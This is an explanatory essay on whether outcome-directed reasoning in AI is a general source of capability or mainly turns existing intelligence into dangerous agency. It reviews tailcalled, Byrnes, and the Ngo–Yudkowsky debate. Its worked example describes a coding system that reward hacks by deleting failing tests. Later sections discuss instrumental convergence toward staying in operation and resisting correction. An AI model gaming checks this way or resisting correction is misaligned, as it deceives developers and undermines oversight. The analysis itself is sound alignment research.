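# Consequentialist Reasoning in AI: A General Source of Capability or a Source of Dangerous Agency?

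## What consequentialist reasoning means in an AI system

In AI research, consequentialist reasoning means choosing actions by their predicted results. A route planner that compares travel times before recommending a road does this in a small way, as does a chess program that looks several moves ahead. The term comes up mostly in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what their designers intend, where researchers disagree about what such reasoning contributes. Some regard it as a general method for producing skill, perhaps the only one that could make a machine better than human experts. Others think that a system can get most of its skill in other ways, and that consequentialist reasoning mainly directs existing knowledge toward goals, which they see as the source of danger. The question matters in practice because developers increasingly train language models, the programs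 behind today's chatbots and coding assistants, based on whether their work succeeds.

Since "consequentialism" also names a theory in ethics, "outcome-directed reasoning" is a less ambiguous label for what AI researchers have in mind.

### Four steps and a formula

A system that reasons in this way does four things:

1. It generates possible actions or plans.
2. It predicts what would follow from each.
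3. It evaluates those predicted results, preferring some to others.
4. It carries out the option with the best evaluation.

In practice the steps overlap. A chess program abandons a line of play halfway if the early positions look bad, so its evaluations affect which moves it generates next. Other systems work backward from the desired result, finding what would cause it, then what would cause that, until they reach something they can do now (programmers call this backward chaining). But prediction and preference both have to be present in some form. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on AI risk, makes this point in *Consequentialist cognition*, an article on Arbital, an online encyclopedia of alignment. When we infer that an agent will do X because it prefers outcome Y, we assume the agent can predict that X leads to Y.

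Forecasts are rarely certain, and decision theory has a standard way of handling that:

$$EU(a) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\, U(o)$$

$a$ is an action, and $o$ is one of its possible outcomes. $P(o \mid a)$ is the probability of that outcome if the system takes the action. $U(o)$ is the outcome's utility, a number for how strongly the system prefers it. The sign $\sum$ means that we add up the products of probability and utility over all the outcomes. The result, $EU(a)$, is the action's expected utility, which is an average of the outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities (Briggs 2014, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*). The rule is to choose the action with the highest expected utility.

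A system needs numerical utilities because a ranking of outcomes can't always determine the better choice when results are uncertain. Suppose a system prefers a finished program to a half-finished one, and a half-finished one to nothing. It can have the half-finished program for certain, or take a gamble with a 60% chance of the finished one and a 40% chance of nothing. If the three outcomes have utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0, the gamble is better, with an expected utility of 0.6 against 0.5. If the half-finished program has a utility of 0.8, the certain option is better, though the ranking is the same.

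No real system lists every outcome of every action, so the formula describes an ideal. A system that compares a few rough forecasts and picks the most promising option is still doing outcome-directed reasoning, though less well than the ideal.

### The moral theory of the same name

In ethics, consequentialism is the thesis that the rightness of an act depends only on its consequences; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists it among the claims that make up classic utilitarianism. Outcome-directed reasoning, by contrast, is a way of choosing acts, and it doesn't require any view about which outcomes are good. A machine that picks whatever leads to the most paperclips reasons this way without having any morals.

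Somebody can also believe that only consequences matter morally and still decide most things by habit or by rule, because stopping to calculate would have worse consequences. The nineteenth-century jurist John Austin observed that no sensible utilitarian wants lovers to kiss for the public good. The essay *‘Consequentialism’ is being used to mean several different things* opens with his remark and adds a third usage, common among effective altruists (people who try to do good by the most effective means). In this usage, the word means the habit of explicitly working out probabilities and benefits, as one might before choosing a charity. None of what follows depends on the ethical theory or on that habit.

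### Prediction, habit and training

A harder distinction is between systems that predict results and systems whose behaviour was only shaped by past results. Yudkowsky calls the second kind "pseudoconsequentialist", and his main example is natural selection. Genes that made spiders weave webs left more copies because webs catch prey, though nothing in evolution predicted that they would. Over many generations, the accumulated effect came to look like design for a purpose, so it is a fair approximation to say that spiders weave webs *because* webs catch prey.

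The difference shows when circumstances change. When humans began to use birth control, evolution did not redesign human desire that same year, as a planner aiming at reproduction would have. Our genes still reflect what led to offspring in the ancestral environment. Yudkowsky suggests that a program that has learned the video game Pong by trial and error may work the same way. It may just repeat moves that came before a win, without predicting what happens if the paddle moves up. Those moves keep winning because Pong stays the same from one game to the next. If someone changed how the ball bounces, the program would keep making the old moves until further training corrected them, while a system that predicted the new bounces could adjust at once.

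The training process is separate from the program it shapes. In the Pong case, a procedure runs many games, records which moves preceded a win and makes those moves more probable. It selects by results whether or not the finished program ever considers them. The finished program may be a set of habits, or it may predict and compare outcomes. Natural selection, which has no foresight, eventually produced humans, who do have it. So we cannot infer that a system reasons about outcomes from the fact that a developer trained it on them. A system can also reason about outcomes without any training, as when a programmer writes a chess search by hand.

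Writers on the subject often use one word for all of this. In *Where do you get your capabilities from?*, the pseudonymous LessWrong author tailcalled counts human planning, evolution, markets, reinforcement learning and gradient descent as consequentialist. Gradient descent is the procedure that adjusts a neural network's internal numbers in small steps to reduce its errors. One reader objected in the comments that the label would then fit an agent that changes its behaviour after pain and keeps it after pleasure, even if everything it did was reflex, so we could no longer infer much from the label about how a system works inside. The objection seems right to me for readers who want to predict behaviour, because the reflex agent and the planner behave differently as soon as something new happens.

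[Correction: the last sentence above is garbled and should read: "The objection has force for anyone who wants to predict behaviour, because the reflex agent and the planner part ways as soon as something new happens."]

A system uses outcome-directed reasoning when it predicts results and prefers some to others. This differs from outcome training, in which developers change a system according to the results of its behaviour, whether or not the system itself predicts anything.

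### Inside one domain and across several

A chess program that searches far ahead reasons thoroughly about outcomes, but only within chess. It chooses among legal moves and predicts board positions. It cannot consider bribing the opponent, because it represents neither bribes nor the opponent.

Human reasoning crosses such boundaries all the time. In Yudkowsky's example, a good move wins a game, the game wins a tournament, and the winner uses the prize money to rent a car and drive to the supermarket for milk. The steps belong to different subjects, and the plan works only for someone who can make predictions across all of them. Yudkowsky considers this cross-domain reasoning a critical part of human intelligence, and most worries about outcome-directed AI concern it.

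Observers can also recognise strong outcome-directed play from the outside. We can describe a weak chess program by its tendencies, such as a habit of advancing its pawns. Arbital contends that for a program far above human level, no such description overrides the expectation that its moves will win. A reader of the article wondered about two superhuman programs, one daring and one defensive, that an expert could tell apart by style. Such a pair seems possible, but it is consistent with Arbital's claim if style affects only the choice between moves that win equally well.

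### Where an AI system's abilities come from

The second step, prediction, needs a world model, which is whatever in a system lets it predict what follows from an action. The world model need not be a separate component or look like a map.

Language models acquire much of their capability in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. People wrote most of that text, and predicting it well requires some of what they knew. For example, a model that consistently completes "2+2=" correctly has learned some arithmetic. Pretraining is therefore close to imitation learning, which trains a system to produce what a skilled person or system would produce in the same situation. The comparison is imperfect because many of the people who wrote the text had no particular skill.

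Reinforcement learning makes behaviour more likely when it earned a higher score, so the source of the score matters a lot. For ChatGPT, OpenAI used scores from people who rated the model's answers. tailcalled points out that these raters judged a suggestion by thinking about it, without carrying it out to see what happened. Verifiable rewards come from an automatic check, such as whether a final answer is correct or software passes its tests. An anonymous commenter under tailcalled's essay proposed improving ChatGPT this way, using practice problems in coding and mathematics. A later reply noted that the comment had anticipated the training of reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1.

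The argument is about capability and agency. Capability is the ability to succeed at a kind of task when given it. Agency is steering events toward some outcome as circumstances change and obstacles arise, and it varies in degree and scope. A model that answers any chemistry question and then stops has a lot of capability and little agency. A thermostat has a little agency, over one temperature, and almost no capability. A chess engine has a great deal of both, but only in chess.

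### A worked example: the failing test

Suppose a developer asks a coding system to make a failing test pass. The system can try to repair the code, which makes the test pass with probability 0.7, or it can delete the test, in which case the automatic check reports no failures with probability 0.99 (it occasionally detects the missing file).

A system that follows a fixed rule does what its programmer wrote. If the rule is "edit the source code and never touch the tests", it tries to repair the code and succeeds 70% of the time. It doesn't consider each option's chance of success when choosing, though the programmer may have done so when writing the rule. The drawback is that somebody has to write a rule for every situation that matters.

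An imitator of programmers does what programmers tend to do. If 95 in 100 would repair the code and 5 would quietly remove the test, a faithful imitator removes the test about 5% of the time. It doesn't compare 0.7 with 0.99 either. Its good sense and occasional bad habits both come from the people it copies.

Suppose an outcome search assigns a score of 1 if the check reports success and 0 if not. Repairing the program has an expected utility of 0.7 and deleting the test has 0.99, so the search deletes the test. This requires no malice or misunderstanding of software. The search may correctly predict that the program will stay broken, but that doesn't lower its score. Earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend is called reward hacking.

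The natural remedy is to also give points for a working program. Suppose a working program adds $w$ points, a successful repair always leaves the program working, and deletion never does. Repair is then worth $0.7 + 0.7w$ and deletion still 0.99, so repair is worth more once $w$ exceeds about 0.41. With $w = 0.2$, the search would still delete tests.

However, this assumes that the search considers only two options. A better plan generator would also find the option of attempting the repair and deleting the test if the repair fails. The check then passes with probability $0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.99 = 0.997$, but the program works with probability 0.7.

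| Plan | Check reports success | Program works | Score: check only | Score: check plus working program ($w = 1$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair the code | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1.40 |
| Delete the test | 0.99 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Repair, then delete if that fails | 0.997 | 0.70 | 0.997 | 1.697 |

The third plan beats honest repair at every value of $w$, because the score still gives credit for a clean report by itself. If only the working program counted, the two plans would tie at 0.7, and a small penalty for a missing test would make honest repair score higher. So a remedy that worked on one search can fail on a more inventive one, even if what the score rewards stays the same.

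Outcome training can also lead a model to delete tests out of habit. If the model sometimes deletes tests during training and the automatic check rewards it, deletion becomes more likely. Locking the test file would be one way to tell habit from prediction. A model acting from habit would try to delete the file anyway, but one that predicts results and knows about the lock would skip the deletion and try something else, which might be the repair or another trick.

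### Two views of what it contributes

According to the source view, outcome-directed reasoning and training on outcomes are a general way to produce capabilities, because a process that keeps what works can find solutions nobody supplied. In tailcalled's version of this view, imitation passes on abilities that such a process produced earlier, so it cannot go far beyond the best humans.

On the conversion view, reasoning from outcomes mainly turns existing intelligence into agency. The first reply in the LessWrong discussion *is there instrumental convergence for virtues* describes this as using the ability to generalise and search to find a policy that meets some criterion unusually well. The danger would then come from this conversion, because a system pursuing a result has reason to get around obstacles and gather whatever means would help. The claim that many goals favour the same means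 is known as instrumental convergence.

A person can hold both views, as Steven Byrnes does. Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI that learns the way brains do, argues in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026) that consequentialism is the only way to reach artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, and that it makes such a system ruthless unless someone finds a way to prevent it. Someone who accepts only the conversion view can hope to build very capable systems from prediction and imitation, without the pursuit of outcomes. Byrnes thinks this hope fails for superintelligence, where it would matter most.

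## The argument that it is a general source of capability

In the 2023 essay *Where do you get your capabilities from?*, tailcalled observes that the world is regular enough for the same subtasks to keep recurring. An AI becomes capable when some process gives it solutions to those subtasks, so one can ask which process does this in any proposed design. tailcalled reviews the known processes and concludes that consequentialism is at the root of all of them.

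This is mostly a claim about how existing skills arose, whereas Byrnes claims that only consequentialism leads to superintelligence. The first claim doesn't imply the second, because selection by results could have produced every skill that exists today without being the only way to produce new ones.

### Where an ability can come from

The oldest method is programming by hand. A programmer notices a common subtask and writes an algorithm for it, using abilities more advanced than the program's own. But there are too many subtasks to handle this way, and many are too complicated for anyone to write down.

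tailcalled concedes that recommending consequentialism sounds like a tautology, since choosing the option that works obviously works. But it is hard to know which option will work before trying it, and doing so requires a good world model.

Imitation is a shortcut, available because the world already contains highly capable agents to copy. tailcalled counts GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, as an example of imitation.

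When human raters give feedback only on how a suggestion sounds, as they did for ChatGPT, tailcalled thinks they are using their own abilities to decide how a computer should behave, roughly as programmers do. A developer can instead have people choose only the goal, and then run the system's actions in reality or in a simulation, which can reveal consequences that the people overlooked.

One commenter's example is probably the best short argument that outcome training can produce skill that nobody supplied. Suppose someone builds a simulator of Newtonian mechanics, fills it with random objects, sets a random goal state and gives a learner control over some of the objects. The builder only has to check that the simulator obeys Newton's laws. A learner that gets good at reaching the goals will have learned something about centripetal force or the conservation of energy, even if the builder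 never meant to teach either and doesn't know the concepts. A rater who instead scored each push by whether it looked sensible could only pass on physics that the rater already knew.

The last main source is prediction of the world. For example, a system can be trained on video to predict later frames from earlier ones. It learns how things behave rather than copying anyone's skill, since most recordings don't show skilled agents at work.

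Some methods combine several sources. In Constitutional AI, a technique from the AI company Anthropic, a language model judges its own answers against written principles, and the developers train it on those judgments. In tailcalled's interpretation, imitating human text first taught the model to recognise descriptions of harm or crime, and the later training used that ability as a world model to steer the model away from harmful answers.

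### Whether the other sources only borrow

tailcalled's first reason for calling consequentialism the root is that the other entries seem to borrow their abilities, a hand-written program from its programmer just as an imitator from the people it copies. If we ask where the people got their abilities, we arrive at learning, culture and eventually evolution, all of which kept what worked.

This is hard to dispute as history, but prediction of the world doesn't fit the pattern, even as tailcalled describes it. A program can learn from decades of weather records to predict tomorrow's weather from today's. It might learn to forecast well, which is an ability, without any forecaster teaching it. tailcalled might answer that a forecast is only useful once somebody acts on it, and the essay does treat prediction mainly as a foundation for other things. But by that standard, diagnosing an illness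 wouldn't be an ability either.

The other possible answer is that gradient descent trained the weather program, and tailcalled counts gradient descent as consequentialism. This saves the claim but removes the contrast between imitation and consequentialism, which the essay depends on. Gradient descent trained GPT-3 too, so if it counts, imitation is itself a form of consequentialism. The "result" that gradient descent responds to in these cases is the size of a prediction error, not something that happened in the world because the system acted.

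The claim has a wide and a narrow version. The wide version is that abilities come from processes that keep whatever does better by some measure. This identifies something that evolution and gradient descent have in common, but it doesn't help a developer choose between more pretraining and more reinforcement learning, because both qualify. The narrow version is that abilities come from predicting or trying out the results of actions. A developer could use this version, but the weather program is a counterexample to it.

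A new ability also need not come from the process that produced existing ones. A map depends on someone having surveyed the land, but a person with the map can find a route that no surveyor walked. tailcalled accepts a limited version of this. An imitator can learn from the best people in every field at once, so it might match top humans everywhere and go slightly beyond any single one of them. The essay offers little argument for putting the limit there.

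### What the no-free-lunch theorems prove

The second, more abstract reason comes from the no-free-lunch theorems, which tailcalled takes to show that capabilities depend on how well a system fits its environment. To develop capabilities, the system has to take in information about that environment, and tailcalled concludes that consequentialism seems necessary for this.

David Wolpert and William Macready published the best-known of these theorems in 1997. They considered search problems in which each of a finite number of options has a score, and a search method tries options one after another without repeating any. They proved that for any two methods $a_1$ and $a_2$,

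$$\sum_{f} P(d_m \mid f, m, a_1) = \sum_{f} P(d_m \mid f, m, a_2)$$

Here $f$ is one way of assigning scores to the options, and the sum runs over all such ways. $m$ is the number of options tried so far, and $d_m$ is the list of their scores. The equation means that if every possible problem counts equally, all methods have the same chance of producing any given list of scores. If a method does better than blind guessing on some problems, it does worse on others by the same total amount. Wolpert had proved a companion result for learning from examples a year earlier.

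For example, suppose three boxes may each contain a prize, which makes eight possible arrangements. One method opens box 1 first and another opens box 3 first. Each finds a prize on the first try in four of the eight arrangements, and at least one prize within two tries in six. Any other order does equally well. But if box 3 always contains a prize in our world, only four arrangements remain. The method that starts with box 3 then succeeds on its first try in all four, while the other does so in only two.

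So tailcalled is right that ability is a fit between a method and an environment, and that without luck the fit has to come from information. But Wolpert and Macready's theorem assumes nothing about how a method came to suit its problems, so this information doesn't have to come from results. We could learn about box 3 by opening boxes many times and keeping the order that worked, which would be outcome training. We could also read a record of past arrangements, watch somebody fill the boxes, or ask. Each gives us the same information, so we would do equally well afterwards.

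A better argument for tailcalled's conclusion would be about the limits of records. There are no records of what happens when you do something that no one has done. Even for familiar things, records can mislead about the effects of actions. People carry umbrellas before it rains, and a system that only observed this would need further knowledge to work out that handing out umbrellas won't bring rain. It could also find out by handing them out. This is a reason to think that an AI has to act to learn some things. But that is a much weaker claim than "the root of all capabilities", because what the AI learns from acting might go into a predictive model and never serve as a reward.

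### Whether choosing by results produces a world model

A commenter on the essay made this same point, arguing that consequentialism only uses world models and doesn't produce them, even with unlimited computing power. If your world model predicts that a chair will hold you, you sit down. If the chair breaks, something has to revise the model. That revision is more like a reflex than a choice among alternatives with predicted results, because a fixed calculation turns the surprising observation into a change of belief.

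tailcalled mostly agreed, and named two exceptions. A system that maximises expected utility has a reason to reduce its uncertainty about anything that affects its goals, so it will go looking for information. Machine-learning researchers also build systems with "intrinsic curiosity", which earn rewards for reaching situations where their models break down. One way to find such situations is to train several models on the same prediction task and look for places where they disagree.

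The commenter wasn't satisfied, and asked what happens if a system is wrong about where it is wrong. Several models could make the same mistake, in which case they would agree and the system would find nothing to investigate. tailcalled replied that reinforcement learning finds where the map lacks information, while unsupervised learning, meaning prediction without labels from people, adds it.

That division seems correct, but accepting it means giving up much of the original claim. Outcome-directed choice decides which data the system collects, while prediction turns the data into a model. That choice matters less when plenty of suitable data already exists. A system that learns from humanity's accumulated writing can learn a great deal before it has to collect data itself, except at the edge of human knowledge, where nobody has collected the data yet.

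### Byrnes's two explanations

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes asks us to imagine an AI that can found a company and run it for years, or invent a new scientific paradigm, all without human help. Almost any random series of actions would fail at this, so something must explain how the AI finds the rare series that succeeds. Byrnes claims that only two explanations work in practice: consequentialism and imitation.

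He thinks that today's language models owe their abilities almost entirely to imitation, and that imitation can't take them far beyond the data. He concludes that superintelligence will arrive in one of two ways. Either language models remain imitators and a different kind of AI becomes superintelligent, which is what he expects, or someone modifies language models so that they draw on the full power of consequentialism.

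Byrnes uses human history as evidence that a system can go far beyond its training data. People today have the same brain design as people in Pleistocene Africa, yet humans invented writing, industry and science without any training data about them. He attributes these inventions to the reinforcement learning and planning in human brains.

Several readers asked how Byrnes could know that there are only two explanations. He granted that conventional programming can also accomplish impressive things, though he doubts that it leads to superintelligence. He added that if another approach looked promising, many people would be working on it and he would have heard of it. This is decent evidence that no third method is ready for use, but weaker evidence that none exists. A similar list from 2010 would probably have left out predicting internet text as a route to general ability.

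Readers also proposed other candidates. One was to let a model think for a long time and then train it on the best of what it writes. Another was to embed language models in larger conventional programs. A different commenter pointed out that people often change their minds because of random observations that surprise them, which is neither imitation nor the pursuit of a goal. This is the same idea as tailcalled's prediction of the world. Byrnes could reply that prediction explains what an agent knows, while he was asking how it finds its actions. But that would mean much of the agent's capability comes from something other than consequentialism.

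Byrnes comes close to accepting this in another thread. A commenter argued that perception and abstraction make humans special, and that our planning is unremarkable. Byrnes agreed that the "secret sauce" of human intelligence is the cortex and that the brain's reinforcement learning isn't especially fancy, but he maintained that reinforcement learning can't be left out. When a proof strategy fails, a mathematician becomes less likely to try it on similar problems, and Byrnes thinks people get good at mathematics, the piano or real estate by learning in this way countless times.

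So Byrnes thinks learning from results is indispensable but isn't the main ingredient. This position is weaker than tailcalled's and closer to the conversion view than the phrase "the full power of consequentialism" suggests.

### The sealed box

The argument depends most on the premise that imitation can't go far past its data. Byrnes defends it in the comments with a thought experiment. Suppose we sealed millions of language models in a box with a virtual world inside for the equivalent of thousands of years. When we opened the box, would we find new sciences and technologies comparable to what humanity produced between 30,000 BC and today?

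Byrnes considers two ways this might happen. First, the models could store their discoveries as text and reread it using a very long context window (the text a model can take into account at one time). He doubts this would work, because models struggle with large amounts of interrelated material when nothing like it is in their weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Second, some mechanism could keep updating the weights, but it would have to select which new ideas are worth keeping. If it keeps whatever the models rate as correct, they will sometimes train themselves on mistakes, become more confident in them and make further mistakes based on them.

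To see how fast this could happen, suppose that each round of retraining preserves 99.9% of what was correct and nothing ever repairs the rest. After 1,000 rounds, about 37% would be left. Preventing this loss requires something to repair the errors. Byrnes argues that to do this, the selection mechanism needs some kind of ground truth, which amounts to an objective, and that it must therefore rest on consequentialism. Over the centuries, what the models learned in pretraining would fade until nearly everything in them came from that selection.

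This argument is convincing for software and formal mathematics. The models can run a program or pass a proof to an automatic checker, and keeping what passes is outcome training under any definition. The case is less clear for physics. The models could keep whichever theories best predict what they observe in the virtual world, which would protect them from drifting into nonsense. But this method rewards accurate prediction rather than the achievement of any goal, so it counts as consequentialism only in the wide sense. A civilisation also has to decide which questions deserve years of work, which instruments to build and when to give up on an idea. Byrnes has the stronger case here, because accurate prediction alone isn't enough to make those decisions.

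The most interesting reply came from a commenter who argued that a good enough imitator would do all of this too. Humans invented writing, so a perfect imitation of humans would also invent it. If language models in the box fail where humans would succeed, the commenter said, they are bad imitators, and their failure is weak evidence about imitation in general. The commenter also asked whether a model could learn by imitation whatever process people use to invent things, along with the social instincts that keep most people from being ruthless.

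Byrnes answered that models are good at imitating Joe today and Joe after a month of studying category theory (a branch of mathematics), but bad at imitating the change from one to the other. If a model is shown 1,000 people who keep diaries while they study the subject for a month, it will learn category theory and the typical beginner's mistakes. Byrnes claims that it won't learn the general process of making sense of a new field in a way that would let it invent one.

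The commenter then asked whether people who can write but can't remember anything for longer than an hour might still invent anything, given enough time and obsessive note-taking. Byrnes thinks not. He imagines competent adults from a century before linear algebra, the mathematics of vectors and matrices, who each work for one hour and leave notes for the next person. The subject consists of dozens of concepts that depend on each other, and however good the notes are, it takes far longer than an hour to absorb them well enough to add anything.

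He developed this into a separate argument in March 2026, in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*. Continual learning means continuing to acquire knowledge and skills after training has ended. When people do this, their brains change. A trained language model has fixed weights, so to imitate a learner it would have to reproduce the effects of millions of changes in the learner's brain using only temporary internal activity.

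Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, information passes once through a fixed stack of layers, each building on the earlier ones. Byrnes proposes training a model on data from before linear algebra existed, then giving it modern textbooks to read in its context window. To understand eigenvectors, the model must first understand matrices and then matrix multiplication. He thinks there are more such steps than the layers can handle in one pass. Because each new token starts at the bottom of the stack with the same weights, he thinks the model would not understand the textbooks however long it worked on them. He predicts that it could not answer tricky questions that go beyond the books.

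A commenter objected that the model can write down what it works out in its late layers, and its early layers can process those words on the next pass. This removes the limit on the number of steps, which is why developers let models reason at length before they answer. Byrnes replied that such notes are just more textbook material, and that no textbook is good enough to explain eigenvectors in a single pass to a reader who has never seen a matrix. The commenter thought that reinforcement learning might teach a model to write explanations that suit its own early layers, though the process might be messy and inefficient, as the human invention of linear algebra was.

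Byrnes acknowledged that nobody had yet run the experiment, so both sides were guessing. His indirect evidence included the large sums companies spend on pretraining data and the trouble models have with unusual private code. This evidence concerns the models of early 2026, and evidence of this kind goes out of date quickly.

Byrnes's conclusion is also narrower than it first appears, because he doesn't deny that someone could build a language model that updates its weights as it goes along. One commenter pointed to Sakana AI, which trained networks to turn a document directly into a small weight update. Byrnes didn't consider this real continual learning, but he also answered more generally that if such a system worked, the learning would come from the procedure that updates the weights, not from imitation. That seems right, but it leaves open how the procedure would choose its updates,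 which the sealed box was supposed to settle.

Others in the field are more optimistic about continual learning. *Teaching AI to learn*, from the news outlet Transformer, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said there was some evidence that the problem is easier than it looks, and that Sholto Douglas, a researcher there, predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (Harrington, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) observes that the field mostly treats the problem as one of managing context, an approach Byrnes considers hopeless. *Prosaic Continual Learning* defends a modest version of that approach. Models already keep notes for themselves, and newer ones use them more sensibly, though Kimi K2.5 still tended to bring up an irrelevant note about an apple that Claude ignored. If the trend continues, such notes should become quite useful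 over 2026 and 2027.

Byrnes could accept all of this, because we can learn little about a thousand years of science in a closed box from notes that help with a project over several weeks.

### Whether problem solving has a shared core

Even if only selection by results can produce superhuman skill, it doesn't follow that the finished system reasons about outcomes, just as it didn't follow for the program that learned Pong. Byrnes can partly avoid this problem because he is considering AI designed to plan. Anyone applying the argument to AI in general has to explain why training for skill would produce a planner.

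Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued about this in a written conversation in September 2021, which the institute later published. Ngo suggested that a system trained mainly to make predictions would lack much of the mental machinery that people use to pursue goals, so it could understand the world much better than humans do while being much less of an agent. He thought, for instance, that an AI could become far better than any human at proving theorems without having any goals in the real world. He saw GPT-3 as some evidence for this, since it could do a range of reasoning tasks and wasn't very agentic.

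Yudkowsky replied that such tasks have more in common than people realise. Solving a hard problem, whether proving a theorem or making a flint axe, means searching for something that leads to a result that scores well. Mathematicians prove small theorems on the way to large ones, which is already a way of pursuing goals. He compared Ngo's proposal to building a system that drives red cars very well but can't drive blue ones. You might train it to refuse to drive blue cars, but it would still be able to, because the two tasks are nearly the same. Humans, similarly, design cars using abilities that evolved for other purposes.

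He also argued that if training favours compact solutions, sufficiently varied tasks should push it toward planning. The world is complicated, so even a simple goal requires complicated behaviour, and producing that behaviour from rules would take an unmanageable number of them. If the right action depends on 20 yes-or-no facts, for example, a complete table of rules has $2^{20}$ entries, or more than a million, while a planner needs only a goal and a model of how the facts interact.

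Ngo accepted the point about complexity. The table exaggerates that point, though, since a neural network doesn't have to store every case separately. The network can learn rules of thumb that ignore most of the 20 facts, and these may be good enough for every case that comes up in training. The pressure toward planning is real, but its strength depends on the tasks.

Yudkowsky conceded that a system could plausibly prove theorems at a superhuman level without being agentic, if an outer program directed the search and the network inside it only recognised patterns. His view of intelligence neither guaranteed nor ruled out that this would work. He worried more about science, because a scientist has to form hypotheses about the real world and design experiments to distinguish between them, which means searching for actions with particular consequences. He therefore expected that current training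 methods would likely find outcome-directed reasoning, and more so as tasks get harder and closer to the real world, but he didn't claim that all skill requires it.

Ngo answered that a system can have a limited ability to reason about how to affect the world. He thought human goal-seeking comes largely from emotions and rewards that evolved because our ancestors had to survive and compete. An AI trained on scientific experiments lasting a few hours might reason very well over that span but lose track of what it was doing after a week, because it never needed a long memory. Yudkowsky was less confident that such limits would hold. He recalled that Transformer-XL, a language model trained on stretches of about 380 tokens, could handle about 4,000.

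Each side also claimed that the other's reasoning was biased. Yudkowsky said that anyone who doesn't know what two abilities have in common will overestimate how easily one can exist without the other. Ngo said that people will tend to lump human abilities together as long as nobody knows how they work. Yudkowsky agreed that this happens too, and gave the example that someone who knew nothing about eyes and ears would assume that any thinking creature must both see and hear.

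In their second conversation, Ngo said that if consequentialism is a deep theory of intelligence, it should have led to successful predictions that nobody had made before. Yudkowsky answered that its predictions are so basic that everyone already takes them for granted. One of his examples was that people want some things more than others, expect some events more than others, and act on both. Another was that if a regulation stops somebody from making money, that person will look for a way around it. Ngo objected that it's easy to find a theory that fits what we already know, and that people often overestimate how well such a theory has done. Yudkowsky replied that natural selection and humans are the only two major examples of general problem solvers to learn from, and that we have to reason from them as well as we can.

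Ngo made the stronger argument on this point. With only two examples, both products of the same history on the same planet, it's very hard to tell which features belong to intelligence and which are accidents. But Yudkowsky did make one falsifiable prediction. If developers train a large neural network until it solves many novel problems, he expects it to weigh possible outcomes by value and likelihood, and to divide limited resources between conflicting plans accordingly. An AI that solved such problems without doing either would be evidence against his view.

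A later essay, *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, includes a conversation in which a participant named John says that the problem lies in the difficulty of the search, not in the AI that decides and acts, where people look for it. An oracle that only wrote plans and never carried them out would still have to search. To write a plan for something very hard, it would have to find one of the few plans that would work among the enormous number that wouldn't. It would go through every step of outcome-directed reasoning except acting, which it would leave to whoever read the plan.

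## The argument that it turns intelligence into agency

Suppose that prediction alone can make a system very capable. Somebody will still want the system to get things done, and on the conversion view the danger enters at that point. The argument draws on several writers and has four premises:

1. A system that only predicts can know a great deal and pursue nothing.
2. Adding a preference over results, and a search for actions that would bring them about, makes that knowledge steer events.
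3. Strong steering toward most goals favours the same means, such as staying in operation, gaining resources and keeping options open.
4. Training a system hard on results tends to produce one that steers.

If all four premises hold, developers who train systems to succeed at difficult tasks will tend to get systems with reasons to resist correction, even if the tasks are harmless. Without the last premise, developers could mostly avoid the risk by choosing not to add the search. Dario Amodei has objected that arguments like this contain many hidden assumptions, so it helps to ask at each premise what someone who rejects the conclusion would have to deny.

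### Knowledge that pursues nothing

A language model in pretraining can't change the text it has to predict, so this training gives no reward for influencing anything. The pseudonymous writer janus observed in *Simulators* that GPT models do not seem to be agents overall. Such a model can continue a poisoner's diary and then a nurse's report, drawing on the same knowledge of poisons for both.

The LessWrong post *agents tools and simulators* compares a model that imitates a chess grandmaster with AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned chess by playing against itself. Both play as if they want to win. But the imitator blunders in positions where the grandmaster probably would, while AlphaZero tries to win from every position.

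To reject this premise, a critic has to argue that a system that predicts well will already have goals. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, give a reason this might be true. People plan, so a system that predicts them well may have to contain something like human judgment, including human motives, and it could use this to make its own plans. Bereska and Gavves also think that agents may emerge by accident inside a model trained only to predict, though they regard such models mainly as simulators.

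WillPetillo (2025), in *Simulators vs Agents*, describes an intermediate case, in which the patterns a model reproduces include the goals and reasoning of human-like agents, and these may drive its behaviour even if the underlying model has no goals. If you ask a model to continue the emails of an unscrupulous trader and connect it to a brokerage account, any trades it makes will be real. So "pursues nothing" may be true of the model across all the texts it could continue but false of a particular use of it. The argument only needs knowledge and pursuit to be separable, and they seem to be. But this is less reassuring than it sounds, because a short prompt can be enough to combine them.

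### Adding a preference and a search

*The Road to Wanting*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares a driver who has memorised the turns of a single route with one who has learned a street map and can plot a route between any two points on it. Yudkowsky and Soares use the example to show that planning generalises better than memorised rules, which is closer to the view that consequentialist reasoning is a general source of capability. But the example also illustrates how intelligence can be turned into agency. Knowing the map doesn't give the driver a destination, but a destination and a way of comparing routes are small additions, and the same map works for any destination.

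The same page describes steering as a matter of degree. A thermostat keeps a house between 70 and 74°F in varied weather without predicting anything, but if its thermometer sticks at 67, it runs the heater forever. Digger wasps do somewhat better. In 1915 the entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre described a wasp that dragged a cricket to her burrow and went inside to inspect it before bringing the cricket in. When Fabre moved the cricket a few inches away while she was inside, she dragged it back and inspected the burrow again. He could repeat this forty times. In another colony of the same species, a wasp skipped the inspection after two or three rounds. Yudkowsky and Soares speculate that a beaver goes further, treating a leak in its dam as something to stop by whatever means work.

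In 2023, AI systems were poor at long tasks such as novel engineering projects, and they showed little that looked like desire. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued in a post that year, *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, that these were more or less the same fact. He used "wanting" in a behavioural sense, in which an AI wants an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. We wouldn't normally say that a blender wants to blend apples, but if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, we might start to talk about its goals without claiming to know how it worked.

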